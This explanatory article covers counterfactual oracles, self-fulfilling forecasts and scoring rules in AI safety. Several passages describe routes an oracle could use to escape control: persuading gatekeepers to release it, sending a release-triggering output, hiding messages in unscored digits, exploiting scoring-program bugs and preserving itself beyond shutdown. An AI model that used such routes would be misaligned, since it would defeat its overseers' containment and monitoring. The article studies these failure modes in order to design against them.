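# Counterfactual oracles: answers that estimate what would have happened had nobody read them

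## Why a forecast that people read can change what it forecasts

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions, with a number or a text. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only on rare, random occasions when its answer stays hidden from everyone. They designed it this way because a forecast that people read can change what it forecasts, a problem economists and sociologists knew about long before anyone worried about AI.

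Oracles appeal to safety researchers because they seem to need only to stay confined and answer accurately. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compared them with AI systems that carry out their owners' wishes or pursue goals of their own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an autonomous AI, and would each call only their own version safe, but they could all agree on a safe oracle. Researchers are still pursuing the idea. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, places it at the centre of the "Scientist AI" programme of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which aims to build systems that predict and never act.

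Even a confined oracle can affect the world through the answers people read, and those answers are what make it useful. Armstrong's 2013 paper describes role-playing experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeepers stood to win $10 by refusing, and three out of five gave in. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the box itself is perfect but consider the worst case, in which at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, a system that maximises reward will produce such an output.

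Even if no such sentence exists, a forecast that people read can still change what it forecasts. This can happen with a single honest-looking number from a system that has no plan to escape and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### The reaction function

Suppose an oracle publishes a probability p that some event will happen. People read p and act on it, and the event then happens with probability r(p). The reaction function r gives this probability for every forecast the oracle might publish. If nobody responds, r is flat, meaning the event has the same probability whatever the forecast. This is the case in astronomy, for example. Merton (1948) remarked in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit.

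Forecasts about people often influence what they predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a forecast of high inflation, which can raise prices by sending shoppers out to buy before their cash loses value. A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that publishing it pushes the outcome away from what was predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a navigation service names the fastest way home from a concert, enough drivers may take that road to jam it. Sometimes this effect is intended, as when some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that teachers can step in and help them graduate.

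A forecast p is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point of the reaction function, when r(p) = p, meaning that the published probability is the true one after people have read it. This is broader than the everyday sense of the phrase. Merton meant a belief that starts out false and comes true because people hold it, but the equation also covers forecasts that would have been true even if unpublished, such as a forecast that the sun will rise.

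### An oracle that announces a bank run

Nothing so far settles which number an oracle will publish. That depends on how its designers reward it, and the standard method is a proper scoring rule: a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true expectation gives the best expected score. Squared error is the most familiar case. The forecaster states p, the event happens (1) or does not (0), and the penalty is the square of the difference. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

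q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The last term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p = q. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. As long as q is fixed, the forecaster cannot change that term, so the best strategy is to report honestly.

The argument assumes that q is fixed. Once people read the forecast, q becomes r(p), so the answer also affects how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster can then score well by describing the world better or by pushing it towards a state that is easier to describe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two strategies learning and steering.

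Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing unless someone publishes a forecast that puts the chance at 50% or more. Such a forecast would frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which would raise the chance of failure to 99%. If r(p) is the probability that the bank fails after a forecast of p is published, then r(p) is 0.05 when p is below 0.5 and 0.99 when p is 0.5 or more.

| Published forecast | Probability of failure that follows | Expected squared error |
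| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.1100 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.2500 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are both self-fulfilling, but 0.99 has the lowest expected penalty of any number between 0 and 1. An oracle that takes the effects of its answer into account, and that its designers reward only for accuracy, will therefore announce a 0.99 probability of a bank run. The forecast will match what then happens, so anyone who checks the record afterwards will find it well calibrated.

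Two things have gone wrong. First, the question "How likely is this bank to fail?" has two correct answers, because the reply affects whether the bank fails. An oracle required to tell the truth could answer either 5% or 99%. Second, the oracle gets a better score by announcing the run, because a bank that is almost sure to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. No depositor, regulator or shareholder would choose between the two futures by how predictable they are.

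Changing the scoring rule does not fix this. The logarithmic rule, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, gives an expected penalty of about 0.199 for the harmless answer and 0.056 for the run, so it still favours the run. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a general proof. If a forecast p stays fixed while the true probability varies, its expected score changes along a straight line, so in at least one direction the score does not fall. If the true probability moves in that direction to p′, the old forecast scores no worse than before, and correcting it to p′ makes the score strictly better. Hence, for any self-fulfilling forecast short of certainty, either all the higher self-fulfilling forecasts or all the lower ones score better. If the rule treats the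 two outcomes alike, the self-fulfilling forecast further from 50% scores better.

Rules that treat the outcomes unequally can reverse the preference. For example, a rule could add a one-point bonus to the squared-error score whenever the bank survives. If q is fixed, no forecast affects the expected bonus, so the rule remains proper. With the reaction function above, the harmless answer now has an expected score of 0.9025, and the answer that causes the run has 0.0001. But the designers must know before each question which outcome is good, and the system they build works to bring that outcome about.

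### When the best-scoring answer is not even true

The oracle in the bank example at least states a true probability, because its reaction function is flat on both sides of the threshold and small changes in the forecast don't affect the outcome. Where the response is gradual, an oracle can gain by slightly misstating the probability. At a self-fulfilling forecast p, the slope of the expected squared error is r′(p)(1 − 2p), where r′(p) is the rate at which the outcome's probability changes with the forecast. Unless that rate is zero or p is exactly one half, a small misstatement in the right direction improves the score.

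Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smoother bank run in which

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 tie with an expected penalty of 0.09 each. But a forecast of 1, meaning that a bank run is certain, does better. It leads to failure with probability 0.946, so its expected penalty is only 0.054. The oracle overstates the danger because doing so makes failure more likely and the outcome easier to predict, which reduces the expected penalty by more than the inaccuracy adds.

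Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for reaction functions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. They also ran 948 simulations of questions with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen linear response to the forecast. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Forecasts often have a great deal of influence in these toy worlds, so the figure is not an estimate for any real oracle, but it suggests that the error need not be negligible.

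### The debate on public prediction, 1928 to 1957

Social scientists had asked whether a true public forecast was possible at all. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 habilitation thesis that it was not, at least for the economy. He held that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself.

Merton's 1948 essay describes the opposite case, and its central parable is also about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent until enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent, which makes the rumour true by the end of the week. Merton complained that the prophet can then cite events as proof that he was right from the start. This complaint also fits the accurate oracle above fairly well. In a footnote, Merton mentions the counterpart, a "suicidal" prophecy that changes behaviour so much that it fails, but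 he sets it aside.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) formally answered the pessimists in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true, using market prices as their case. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog. Both papers show that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast.

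A graph shows this for a single probability. The horizontal axis is the published forecast, the vertical axis is the resulting probability, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of r starts at or above the diagonal on the left edge and ends at or below it on the right edge. If the curve is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a forecast that is still correct after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts with many components.

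Doubts remained after the proof. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy set in motion the events that fulfilled it. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some later critics rejected the continuity assumption as a false picture of how societies respond. Continuity guarantees a self-fulfilling forecast but isn't required for one (the first bank example has a jump and two fixed points), while a jump in the wrong direction leaves no such forecast. Suppose the bank has a 60% chance of failing if left alone, and a published forecast of 50% or more brings a rescue that cuts the risk to 5%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a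 statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, deals with the jump by letting the forecaster randomise. In the rescue case, an oracle could publish 49% about four times in five and 51% otherwise. With the proportions set exactly, the average forecast and the average rate of failure are both 49.4%. Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can always find forecasts that pass tests of this general kind, including much stricter ones, however people respond. But passing these tests doesn't make each forecast accurate. A depositor who reads 49% faces a 60% risk, and one who reads 51% faces a 5% risk. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can meet a demanding standard of calibration while explaining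 none of the variation in outcomes.

Grunberg and Modigliani only needed to show that a correct forecast exists, because they were answering people who thought it impossible. Someone building an oracle needs to know which forecast will come out, and their theorem doesn't determine that. It guarantees that the curve meets the diagonal at least once, but in the smoother bank run they meet three times. The theorem also doesn't help anyone find a crossing. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster who wants to compute one must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast.

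Trial and error will find a fixed point in many cases, but which one it finds depends on the starting point. In the smoother example, a forecaster could publish a forecast, observe how often banks in that position fail, publish the observed rate next time, and repeat. Forecasts that start below 60% drift to 10%, and those that start between 60% and 100% drift to 90%. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* makes a similar point about training an AI, where the fixed point reached depends on how training began and on details of the procedure. This may be better than a system that selects the most predictable future on purpose, but the process still doesn't favor outcomes that are good for depositors.

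Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the reply. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the announcement makes that number correct. An answer of 0.8 would also make itself correct, though precariously. Whichever number the oracle gives, it makes a decision about her company, and her question gives it no basis for that decision. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values so that it has nothing to choose. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead ensure that the answer cannot affect the outcome whenever the oracle is scored.

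## The erasure design and the answer it rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracle for questions about some quantity F that will have a definite value by a later date, such as the price of a share at the end of next month. Suppose Alice asks for that price. One round of question and answer, or episode, then runs like this:

1. The oracle writes its answer, o, to a sealed store that nobody can read yet.
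2. A random device decides whether the erasure event, E, happens. The designers fix its probability in advance, at 1 in 100 for example.
3. If E does not happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Alice reads o only after that.
4. If E happens, neither Alice nor anyone else reads o. Once the share price is known, a program compares it with o and gives the oracle its score.

The oracle is therefore rewarded only for answers that Alice never reads. She still gets useful answers because the oracle must commit to each answer before the draw decides whether it goes to her or to the scoring program, so it can't prepare a good answer for one and a careless answer for the other.

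Some bets on horses work the same way. If the bookmaker refunds the stake when a horse doesn't run, a bettor only has to consider how the horse would do if it ran, even if she expects it not to. The counterfactual oracle has a similar bet on F, which is cancelled whenever someone is going to read the answer.

### Deriving the best answer

Let I_E be a number that is 1 when the erasure event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and let S(F, o) be the score for answering o when the quantity turns out to be F. The reward is

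R = I_E S(F, o),

and the expected reward for answering o is

E(R | o) = P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E, o).

Here E followed by a bracket means an expected value, and E alone means the erasure event. The designers have fixed P(E), so the oracle's choice of o affects only the last factor, the expected score in rounds where the answer stays hidden. In those rounds nobody reads o and nobody reacts to it, so

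E(F | E, o) = E(F | E).

The oracle that announced a bank run improved its score by changing the outcome. Here the answer cannot change the outcome in any round that counts. A proper scoring rule then works as intended, and the best answer is

o = E(F | E),

which is the value the oracle expects F to take if nobody reads its answer.

The result holds for a whole family of scoring rules. Take any smooth function g that is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere, and let g′(o) be its slope at o. The score is

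S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

Write μ for E(F | E). Since F enters this formula only through a multiplication by g′(o), the expected score given erasure depends on the average of F and on nothing else about it:

g(o) + (μ − o)g′(o).

This is the height, at μ, of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. A line that touches an upward-curving graph lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact. The height at μ therefore can't exceed g(μ), and it equals g(μ) only if o = μ. With any other answer, the oracle loses the gap between the line and the graph at μ.

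Squared error corresponds to g(o) = o². The formula then gives

S_g(F, o) = 2oF − o² = F² − (F − o)²,

which is the squared-error penalty with its sign reversed, plus F². An oracle that can't influence F can't influence the extra term either, so it makes no difference to the best answer, and a wrong answer costs exactly (μ − o)².

The extra term matters a great deal if the oracle is scored on answers that people have read. In the first bank example, the rule 2oF − o² would then give an expected score of 0.0025 to the harmless answer of 0.05 and 0.98 to the answer of 0.99, which causes the run. It favours the second answer far more strongly than plain squared error does. If the oracle is scored only on erased answers, the two rules rank every answer in the same order.

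For the same bank, plain squared error (where lower is better) gives these figures:

| Answer | Expected squared error if people read it first | Expected squared error given erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.1100 | 0.1100 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.9311 |

The columns differ only in the last row. When the answer is hidden, nothing frightens the depositors and the risk stays at 5%, so 0.99 is a bad forecast and the best answer is 0.05.

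The derivation also works where no single public forecast can come true. In the rescue example, where the bank has a 60% chance of failing if left alone, the counterfactual oracle's best answer is 0.60. Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's proof, the derivation requires no assumptions about how people respond to a forecast. But 0.60 won't be the bank's chance of failing once the regulator reads the answer and steps in.

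The probability of an erasure, P(E), doesn't affect the best answer either. Suppose the score is 1 minus the squared error. If erasures happen 1 time in 10, answering 0.05 has an expected reward of 0.095 and answering 0.99 has 0.007. If they happen 1 time in 100, both rewards are ten times smaller, but the first is still about fourteen times the second. Designers can therefore make erasures rare, so that they lose few answers, without changing the answer that a perfect maximiser gives. Rare erasures are worse for an oracle that is still learning, because at the lower rate it gets feedback from only one round in a hundred.

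### Several questions, and the likeliest value

Alice can ask many questions in one episode, as long as a single draw hides all the answers or none of them. The reward is then I_E times the sum of the scores, and the derivation applies to each answer separately.

The design would fail if each answer had its own separate 1-in-100 chance of erasure. Suppose the oracle maximises its total score on two questions about the first bank, whether it will fail and whether its shareholders will be wiped out, and that these two things always happen together. If it answers 0.05 to both, each answer has an expected squared error of 0.0475 when it counts. If it answers 0.99 to both, then in 99 of every 100 cases where one answer counts, people read the other and start a run. The expected error falls to about 0.019. The oracle scores better by starting the run, because the people who read one answer make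 the other accurate.

Another problem is that E(F | E) is an average, which can be a poor description of what to expect. If a court ruling will move a share's price to either 10 or 90, with equal chances, the best-scoring answer is 50, even though the price will not be 50 in either case. Alice can instead ask for the most likely value and its probability. The oracle names a value v and a probability q, and the scoring program sets X = 1 if F equals v and X = 0 otherwise.

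The choice of rule now affects the ranking of answers, which it did not before. Suppose the possible prices have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under plain squared error, an oracle that states the true probability of its chosen price has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which comes to 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16, so the least likely price scores best. The oracle could even name an impossible price, give it a probability of zero and get a perfect score. The rule 2qX − q² fixes this. Stating the true probability is still optimal, and the expected score is then q², which comes to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the most likely price scores best. The two rules differ by a term that depends only on X. That term did not affect the ranking when the oracle could not choose the event, but it does here because the oracle chooses it. More generally, the rule works if g is convex and rises with q.

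### Where the idea came from

The idea of asking about a discarded forecast goes back at least to 2012. That March, Muehlhauser (2012) argued in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that a powerful enough predictor would account for its own effect on the world and so favour predictions that make themselves true. A commenter suggested building in a quantum random number generator that would occasionally make the predictor print "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow". Users would then ask only for predictions conditional on that message appearing.

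The commenter had started from the observation that decision-making programs routinely use forecasts without getting into a loop. Each forecast is conditional on a particular decision and affects the world only through that decision. Another forum member had described the self-fulfilling predictor the year before and contrasted it with a forecast for a world without the predictor. That member replied that they had never thought of asking for the second kind of forecast.

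Another comment raised a practical problem. To follow an instruction like "assume that you print nothing", a predictor has to recognise itself in its own model of the world, and a rough model may contain nothing it would recognise. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design mostly avoids this by putting the condition in the reward rather than in an instruction. The oracle then has to work out which answers score well, and only erased answers can score.

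On 3 June 2015, Armstrong (2015), in *An Oracle standard trick*, recommended a version of the idea as a default precaution for every oracle. It relied on what he called a false thermodynamic miracle. The designers pick an event so improbable that it will never happen in practice, such as random thermal noise overwriting the oracle's message, and they write a utility function that is constant unless the event happens. If the event has probability ε, the oracle's expected utility is

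(1 − ε)C + ε × (expected utility if the event happens).

The answer has no effect on the first term, so the oracle chooses the answer that maximizes the second and behaves as though nobody will read it.

Several readers took this to mean that the oracle would hold a false belief, and worried that the belief would spoil its other answers. One asked why an AI that expected no readers would write anything. Armstrong replied that the oracle knows people will read its message, and that the design changes what it values. He also thought that a value system was more likely than an odd decision rule to survive an AI's changes to itself. A critic still objected to any design that separates what an AI believes from what it does. But the oracle acts on its true beliefs, including those about when its answer affects its utility.

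*Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016), the first draft of the later paper, described three ways of getting useful information out of an oracle safely. The 2017 paper presents two, the counterfactual oracle and a "low-bandwidth" oracle that picks its answer from a short list of permitted ones. By then an ordinary lottery had replaced the near-impossible event of the 2015 version. That version works only if the designers can write the oracle's utility function directly, because an event that never happens produces no scores. A lottery draw that comes up once in a hundred rounds produces real scores, which the designers can also use for training.

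The design may not need a reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether it could instead use a simple sequence predictor, which continues a series of data and has no reward to maximise. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that it could, and that such a predictor can still give the counterfactual answer.

### An answer that would free the oracle

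Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design against their worst case, in which some output K would get the oracle released and so bring it the highest possible reward. How K works isn't part of the model, but it might be a persuasive argument or a blueprint with a hidden flaw.

The highest reward here is 1, and the score is again 1 minus the squared error. An ordinary oracle's reward depends on answers that people read. On the bank question, it can expect a reward of at most 0.9901, even if it causes the run, whereas K gives it a reward of 1.

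If the counterfactual oracle outputs K and there is no erasure, the episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads K. The release still happens, and it may be a catastrophe for everyone else, but it adds nothing to the reward the oracle was maximising when it chose its answer. If there is an erasure, nobody reads K or releases anything, and the scoring program treats K as an estimate of F, probably a terrible one. Since K can earn a score only as an estimate, it can't beat E(F | E).

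This removes the oracle's reason to choose K for its effects. The oracle would still send K if K happened to be the best estimate. That would be a remarkable coincidence for a number with a few digits, but a long text leaves more room for an answer to be both accurate and dangerous.

The scoring program also has to score everything that Alice can see. Suppose it rounds each answer to the nearest cent while Alice's screen displays thirty decimal places. The spare digits then don't affect the reward, so nothing in the design discourages the oracle from putting a message in them.

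### What the result depends on

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a box that leaks nothing, so an erased answer stays hidden. The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw. If it knew no erasure was coming, it would get zero reward whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to answer well or to avoid K.

The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, a decent answer scores higher when erasure happens, so an oracle with any control over the draw would try to cause erasures. If the score is the negative squared error, erasure can only lower the oracle's score, so it would try to prevent them. Adding 1 to the score therefore reverses this incentive, even though it doesn't affect the derivation.

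The draw should be unrelated to F except through hiding the answer. If erasure happened whenever the data centre lost power instead of at random, E(F | E) would be the expected share price given a power cut. Even with a random draw, Alice will notice that her answer is missing, and the estimate includes the effects of whatever she does next, such as asking again.

F also needs a source that the designers choose beforehand and that provides a value whether or not anyone reads the answer, such as a stock exchange's published closing prices. If the designers instead define a good answer as one that satisfies Alice, they can't score an erased answer, because she never reads it. *An Oracle standard trick* offers a partial remedy for such cases. The designers isolate the first reader, measure accuracy by her reaction, and set up the utility function so that the oracle acts as if a nuclear bomb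 will go off before she can talk to anyone else. The oracle could still gain by manipulating her, but not by influencing the outside world through her.

Even when an answer is erased before anyone reads it, a program still scores it. If some output could exploit a bug in that program to record a perfect score, that output would be the oracle's best answer, and erasure would not prevent it. A program that accepts one number within a set range and does a line of arithmetic is hard to attack, much harder than one that has to judge an essay.

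Finally, the oracle must attach no value to anything that happens after shutdown. In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion of the design, one participant asks why anyone should assume that shutdown will work, since the oracle needs some time to think and train, and a sufficiently intelligent one might use that time to preserve itself elsewhere. Participants also discuss whether an oracle might have preferences that span episodes. If it did, it could send K every time and wait for the first round without an erasure. Designers who write the reward themselves can in theory confine it to one episode, but the safety of the design depends on the oracle maximising that reward and nothing longer-term.

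The bank example shows roughly how much a small failure would matter. Suppose the oracle gives weight w to the reward of 1 that release would bring after shutdown, and that K scores 0 when erased. If erasures happen 1 time in 100, answering 0.05 has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.9525, or about 0.0095, and sending K has an expected reward of 0.99w. K is better once w exceeds about 1%. If erasures happen half the time, w would have to exceed 95%. Alice loses few answers when erasures are rare, but a slight interest in the future is then enough to make K worth sending.

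## What the answer is an estimate of

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) illustrated the design with an experiment on 26 imaginary companies whose profits depend partly on luck. A version without the luck simplifies the arithmetic. The companies are numbered from 1 to 26. If nobody sees a forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people see a forecast p, the company makes 70% of 26 − i plus 60% of p. In each episode the oracle, a small neural network, forecasts the profit of one company picked at random. It learns only from episodes in which the forecast stays hidden.

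For the company with an erased profit of 10, a fully trained oracle answers 10. Once people read that answer, the company makes 0.7 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 13. To come true after publication, a forecast p would have to satisfy p = 7 + 0.6p, which gives p = 17.5.

| Profit if nobody reads a forecast | Oracle's answer | Profit once people read that answer | Self-fulfilling answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
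| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 17.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

As the network trains, its error goes to zero on erased episodes but not on the episodes people read. If F is the profit when the answer is erased, the trained oracle answers F. When people read that answer, the company makes 1.3F, so the answer is off by 0.3F and the squared error is 0.09F². F² averages 212.5 over the 26 companies, so the mean squared error on read episodes stays at about 19.1 however long training lasts.

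The oracle's answer was never meant to include the amount that publication added to the profit, which is the missing 3 in the example. The published forecasts were lower than the profits that followed for 25 of the 26 companies, but this doesn't mean that the oracle was badly trained. The oracle could remove the error on published forecasts by raising every answer by 75%. Its mean squared error on erased episodes would then be about 119.5, so training on those episodes pushes it away from such answers. If a network instead learned from published episodes, adopting each observed profit as its next forecast, its forecasts would climb from 10 towards 17.5.

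In Armstrong's original, noisier experiment, the companies' average profits range from 23 down to −2, and each profit varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Even a perfect forecaster therefore has a mean squared error of 1 on erased episodes and about 15.5 on published ones. Early in training, the network's error was smaller on published forecasts than on erased ones, because publishing a forecast pulls the profit partway towards it, even when the forecast is a random guess. Armstrong says that the oracle can never predict the final profit correctly once people know its prediction, unless the profit is zero. That is true of an oracle that reports the erased profit, but a forecast 75% higher would be correct on average.

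### Three meanings of "if the answer is erased"

The oracle's answer is the value to expect if nobody reads it, but "if" is ambiguous here. A dice game from Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) helps separate the meanings. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers.

- What is the average score among throws where the red die happens to land on six? The green die averages 3.5, so the answer is 9.5.
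- What would the average score be if someone swapped the red die for one with a six on every face? This is also 9.5.
- A player has just thrown a green 2 and a red 3. What would that throw have scored with the loaded red die? The green die would still show 2, so the answer is 8.

These questions are conditional, interventional and counterfactual respectively. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), a paper about AI systems that predict traffic, describes them as the levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Answers to conditional questions do not in general settle interventional ones, and neither kind settles counterfactual ones.

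The conditional reading is E(F | E), the average of F over episodes in which the erasure event happens to occur. The interventional reading, usually written E(F | do(E)), is the expected value of F if someone forces an erasure. The counterfactual reading concerns one particular episode that has already ended. In the episode where Alice read the answer and the company made 13, it is what the company would have made had the answer been erased.

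The oracle's score rewards the conditional expectation. A random draw makes the interventional expectation the same number. To see why, write F₁ for the value the quantity would take in an episode if the answer were erased, and F₀ for the value it would take if people read it. Each episode reveals only one of the two. Episodes with an erasure reveal F₁, so

E(F | E) = E(F₁ | E).

The random device has no connection with the company, so the episodes it picks are a fair sample of all episodes, and

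E(F₁ | E) = E(F₁).

The right-hand side is the expected value when someone imposes an erasure. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason, because if doctors chose who got the drug, the treated patients might differ from the others in ways unrelated to the drug.

The two expectations differ when the erasure and F share a cause. Suppose again that an oracle's answers are erased only when its data centre loses power, and that the data centre is on the same grid as the company's factory. With no forecast to read, the company makes 10 in an ordinary month and 4 in a month with a power failure, and failures come in 1 month out of 100. The expected profit given erasure is 4, because erasure happens only in months with a power failure. If someone deletes the answer by hand, the power supply is unaffected, and the expected profit is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94. An oracle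 scored only when a power failure erases its answer would answer 4, so Alice would always read a forecast for a month with a power failure, even though she sees answers only in months without one.

The distinction between conditioning and intervening also applies to the answer itself. The derivation of the best answer assumed that E(F | E, o) is the same for every answer o. This holds if o can matter only through its effects, since an erased answer has none. But an oracle could treat its own choice as evidence, reasoning that if it is about to answer 12, it must have received good news about the company. Heitzig notes that conditioning on a report and imposing it give different results only when a predictor models the process that generates its own report. They give the same result if hypothetical reports come to the predictor from outside.

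*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a quantity forecast-invariant under a condition if, once the condition holds, its distribution is the same whatever the forecast. The derivation needs this property. In a stylised version of the paper's Covid-19 example, the authorities impose restrictions whenever the forecast chance of a surge in cases is above one half, and the restrictions always prevent the surge. No single forecast can then be right, but a pair of conditional forecasts can, namely that a surge is certain without restrictions and impossible with them. Conditioning on the authorities' decision removes the forecast's influence because the forecast acts only through that decision. Conditioning on erasure works the same way, but one step earlier, because erasure stops people from reading the forecast.

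### What the answer leaves out about a single occasion

The oracle estimates the average profit when its answer is erased, which can differ from what would have happened on a particular occasion had nobody read the answer. In the noisy version of the experiment, suppose a company's profit averages 10 when the answer is erased. The oracle answers 10, people read it, and the company makes 13.7. A published forecast of 10 makes the profit 0.7F₁ + 6, where F₁ is what the company would have made on this occasion had the answer been erased. F₁ was therefore 11, above the average because the company was having a slightly lucky year.

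This calculation follows the standard method for counterfactuals, which is to infer the company's luck from what actually happened, change the one thing in question, and run the same mechanism again. It requires the reaction function and the actual outcome. The oracle may lack a model of how people react to forecasts, and the outcome is not available when it answers. Its best estimate is then 10 on all three readings, because a random draw carries no information about the company's luck. The readings give different values only once the profit is known, which is after the oracle has answered.

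Even complete records of both kinds of episode may not show what would have happened on one occasion. Suppose half of all banks fail when the answer is erased, and half fail when people read it. Reading the answer may have no effect, or it may save every bank that would have failed and ruin every bank that would have survived. Both possibilities produce the same records. If a bank failed after people read the answer, then without readers it would still have failed in the first case but survived in the second. Statisticians can often put bounds on a probability they can't determine, but here the records are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that the bank would have survived.

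The name "counterfactual oracle" implies a little more than the design provides. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws it as a twin diagram of one world where people read the answer and another where nobody does, which suggests a comparison within a single episode. The training signal, however, comes only from averages over different episodes. That is enough for forecasting, since Alice wants a number before the event, but not for deciding in court whether a published forecast ruined a particular bank.

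### An oracle with no illusions about its readers

Like the 2015 version of the design, this one doesn't require the oracle to believe anything false. The oracle can be 99% sure that Alice will read its answer, and can know that the company will then make 13. It still answers 10, because only erased answers earn a score. Similarly, a doctor who is about to prescribe a drug can say how the illness would develop without it.

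In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes distinguish two ways of building an oracle that predicts a world unlike its own. One is to give it a counterfactual objective, so that it models the real world, including its own place in it, and uses that model to answer questions about a different one. The other is to give it a false model of the world, so that it tries to predict reality but leaves out the fact that people will read its predictions. Random erasures produce a counterfactual objective, which Rubi and Johannes think is much easier to build. To produce the false model, designers would have to find and remove the parts of the network that represent the oracle's own role, or else censor the training data. The censorship would have to be extreme, since an oracle might infer that it exists from something as ordinary as the fact that machines can make predictions.

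They would still prefer the ignorant oracle, because an AI that doesn't realise it can affect the world is easier to keep harmless. A well-informed one is like someone at a party whose friends ask whether Superman would beat Harry Potter. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may pick the answer that impresses their friends in the real one. A counterfactual oracle that behaves differently does so because its reward gives it nothing to gain from the effects of its answer, not because it is unaware of them.

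Rubi and Johannes also worry that nobody can check answers about counterfactual worlds, so training might favour an oracle that imagines worlds that are easy to predict. This is a real difficulty for worlds that never occur, but erased episodes do occur, and a company's profit in one of them can be checked just as it can in any other episode.

The probability of erasure also has to be more than zero, because a conditional probability is calculated by dividing by the probability of the condition, and is undefined if that probability is zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the Scientist AI programme, proposes asking a predictor how probable an event would be if the predictor's output were deleted immediately. But the paper warns that if this imagined scenario contradicts what the predictor has learned from its data, any probability could look acceptable.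 An oracle trained on real erasures doesn't have this problem.

### Answers that nobody grades

Alice sees only answers that are not scored. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post on how the design translates into machine learning, treats an erasure as simply the selection of an episode for training. Because the random draw comes after the answer, an oracle that estimates the erased value well in training episodes also does so in the episodes Alice reads.

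An auditor therefore has to test an oracle on the stored answers from erased episodes. In the noiseless experiment, comparing read answers with actual profits gives a mean squared error of 19.1 for a perfect oracle and zero for one that gives self-fulfilling answers. If 1 episode in 100 is erased, the auditor needs about 10,000 episodes to get 100 usable answers.

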